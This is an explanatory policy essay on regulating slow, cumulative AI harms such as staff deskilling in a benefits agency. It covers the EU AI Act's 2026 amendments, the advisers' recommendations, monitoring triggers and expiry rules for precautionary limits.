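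That pause was short because the scientists wanted to answer a specific question about containment, and it disrupted little work because few laboratories could do the experiments. A general pause on AI would affect far more people, and researchers would have no such question to answer. They would also learn little from it about harms that appear only after years of use. If one agency paused new hand-overs while it retrained its officers, that would be much closer to what the biologists did.

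### Harm spread over many systems

Regulators often set limits for each system, but such limits can miss the combined effect. Suppose a rule forbids any AI system that removes more than 15% of an agency's remaining human checks. The agency buys four systems from four suppliers, and each removes 14%. All four comply, but staff now check only 55% of claims (0.86⁴), which is below the 60% the agency needs in an outage.

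A similar problem can arise between agencies. Each of 100 agencies might plan to borrow staff from its neighbours during an outage. The plan works if their systems fail at different times. If all 100 rely on the same underlying model, they may all need to borrow on the same day, when nobody has staff to lend. An inspector who visited only one agency could miss this risk, because that agency's plan would look sensible on its own.

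A limit on the total avoids both problems. The rule could require every agency to be able to decide 60% of its claims without AI, however many systems it buys. Borrowed staff would count toward that capacity only if the lender uses a different model. This applies the reasoning of America's former cumulative-impact rule to an agency's capacity, and leaves the agency free to choose the systems that help claimants most.

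### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mostly regulates one system or model at a time. The housing-benefit agency's system would count as high-risk, because that category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. Its supplier would have to monitor it after sale and report serious incidents, and the agency would have to assign trained people to oversee it.

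These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, as Euronews (2025) reported. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Subject | Original rule | Rule since July 2026 |
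|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as benefits, hiring and credit | Duties start in August 2026 | Duties start in December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Duties start in August 2027 | Duties start in August 2028 |
| Form of the supplier's monitoring plan | The Commission sets a binding template | The Commission publishes guidance and a voluntary template by September 2027 |
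| National sandboxes | Each country opens one by August 2026 | Each country opens one by August 2027 |
| Staff's understanding of AI | Employers ensure a sufficient level as far as they can | Employers support its development but need not guarantee any level |

From 2 December 2026, the same regulation bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The duty concerning staff's understanding of AI, which had applied since February 2025, is now weaker, although the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* concludes that nothing already in force was rolled back.

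The Act's provisions on systemic risk have applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must assess and reduce risks that could spread widely and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice requires its signatories to assess four risks in every case (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and to look for others.

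The phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough to include slow harm, and the code treats compounding effects and irreversibility as signs of systemic risk. But the Act ties the risk to the capabilities of these models. If young people cannot find first jobs because thousands of firms use a dozen different models, each developer can plausibly say that its model did not cause the shortage.

The duties for high-risk systems have a different gap. Monitoring after sale checks whether the system performs well and still complies with the Act. A system could pass every check while the officers who use it forget how to judge a claim. Incident reporting covers incidents and malfunctions with serious consequences, such as death, a breach of fundamental rights law, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The agency's 30 changes might cause no such incident before the outage. Finally, the people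 who oversee the system must be competent to supervise it, but supervising it is easier than doing its work during a week-long outage.

A further exemption covers private companies' high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start. The duties apply to these systems only after "significant changes" to their design. The European Parliament and Council did not specify how to treat many minor changes that are significant together, so the exemption has the same problem of incremental risk. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

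The Act therefore only partly covers slow, cumulative harm, and nobody has a clear duty to measure the combined effect of many systems on an institution. The Commission could partly address this without a new law by recommending, in its guidance on monitoring plans due in September 2027, that suppliers and their customers test how well staff work without AI.

### The European advisers' statement

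On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published a joint statement. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice and warn that societies are growing more dependent on AI. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) lists four recommendations: Europe should keep its rules strong, let companies develop and deploy AI only as fast as the danger allows, acquire its own means of testing models, and set up a safety system that keeps learning.

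The second recommendation leaves the most room for benefits. The advisers would let lower-risk uses spread faster but would require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. Reversibility is a useful separate criterion because, as with CFCs, officials can judge it before they know of any harm.

The effect of the advice would still depend on whether officials classify each change separately or the plan as a whole. Each of the agency's 30 changes is easy to reverse in its first week, so officials who assessed them separately could let all 30 go ahead quickly. If they assessed the whole plan, they would find that the agency could not reverse it within a year and that it needed stronger safeguards. The advisers also recommend both continuous monitoring and learning from near misses, but monitoring is better suited to a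 slow loss of skills. Their statement does not bind the Commission.

### Triggers that stay where they are

A monitoring programme protects people only if a bad result leads to action. Suppose the agency's officers must catch at least 85% of planted errors, and their catch rate falls by one percentage point a year. If retraining takes a year and begins when the rate is 86%, it will finish as the rate reaches the limit. A round of 10,000 tests can also be wrong by about 0.7 points, so 87% is a safer trigger. The agency should decide its response in advance, such as stopping further hand-overs and starting retraining within a month.

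People can move a trigger without deciding to. The designers of the space shuttle's booster rockets did not intend hot gas to damage the rubber seals in the joints, but engineers found some damage after the second flight, in 1981. More flights came back with damaged seals, and managers took each safe landing as evidence that the damage was acceptable. In January 1986 a joint failed, destroying the shuttle *Challenger* and killing its crew of seven. An agency could do the same by treating 87% as a warning, then 86%, then 85%, because claimants were still getting paid.

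Lawmakers at least changed the AI Act's timetable openly, by voting on it and publishing their reasons. The Commission had first proposed to start the high-risk duties when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as decisions about public benefits. The final version has fixed dates, which give companies and agencies more certainty. But because lawmakers have already postponed a deadline once when preparations were late, some companies may expect another delay and put off preparing.

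### Expiry dates and who decides

A precaution also needs a rule for when it ends. Under the Commission's guidelines of 2000, this depends on the state of knowledge and not necessarily on a date, so officials should keep a measure while the evidence is incomplete and the risk is too high for society to accept. This rule suits slow harm. The agency's smaller testing programme needs four years to detect a decline, so a two-year limit would expire before the results could justify keeping or dropping it.

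Without a date, however, a temporary limit can become permanent. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from 1986 and promised to assess the effects and consider other limits by 1990. The limits were still zero more than three decades later. Many people welcome that result, and some whale populations have recovered. But members continued to disagree about whether to allow any whaling, and more data on whale numbers could not settle that disagreement. Tight budgets and political priorities can also delay research or review, but under the European Commission guidelines, governments should not use them to excuse long delays. When governments set a limit on AI, they could follow that advice by also funding the study needed to end it.

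What happens to a precaution if nobody acts by its review date matters as much as the date itself. Under the AI Act, certain Commission powers to amend the rules last five years and renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Automatic renewal makes sense for a reserve of trained staff, because an accidental lapse would be hard to undo. Automatic expiry makes more sense for a ban on a useful tool, because the ban's supporters should have to show that it is still needed. An official could choose the default according to which mistake would be harder to correct.

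Those who gain from a change should not also judge its safety. The EU code of practice for general-purpose models separates some responsibilities for risk within an AI company, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This division may make a developer more careful, but nobody in these roles is responsible for an agency that uses products from ten developers.

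The agency needs its own division of roles. The 2000 guidelines treat the acceptable level of risk as a political decision, so Parliament could set the 85% minimum. An independent body could run the tests and publish every score, and the director would carry out the agreed response. Parliament could later vote to lower the minimum to 80% and explain why. The director, whose budget depends on the savings, could not lower it alone in the year the score fell to 86%.
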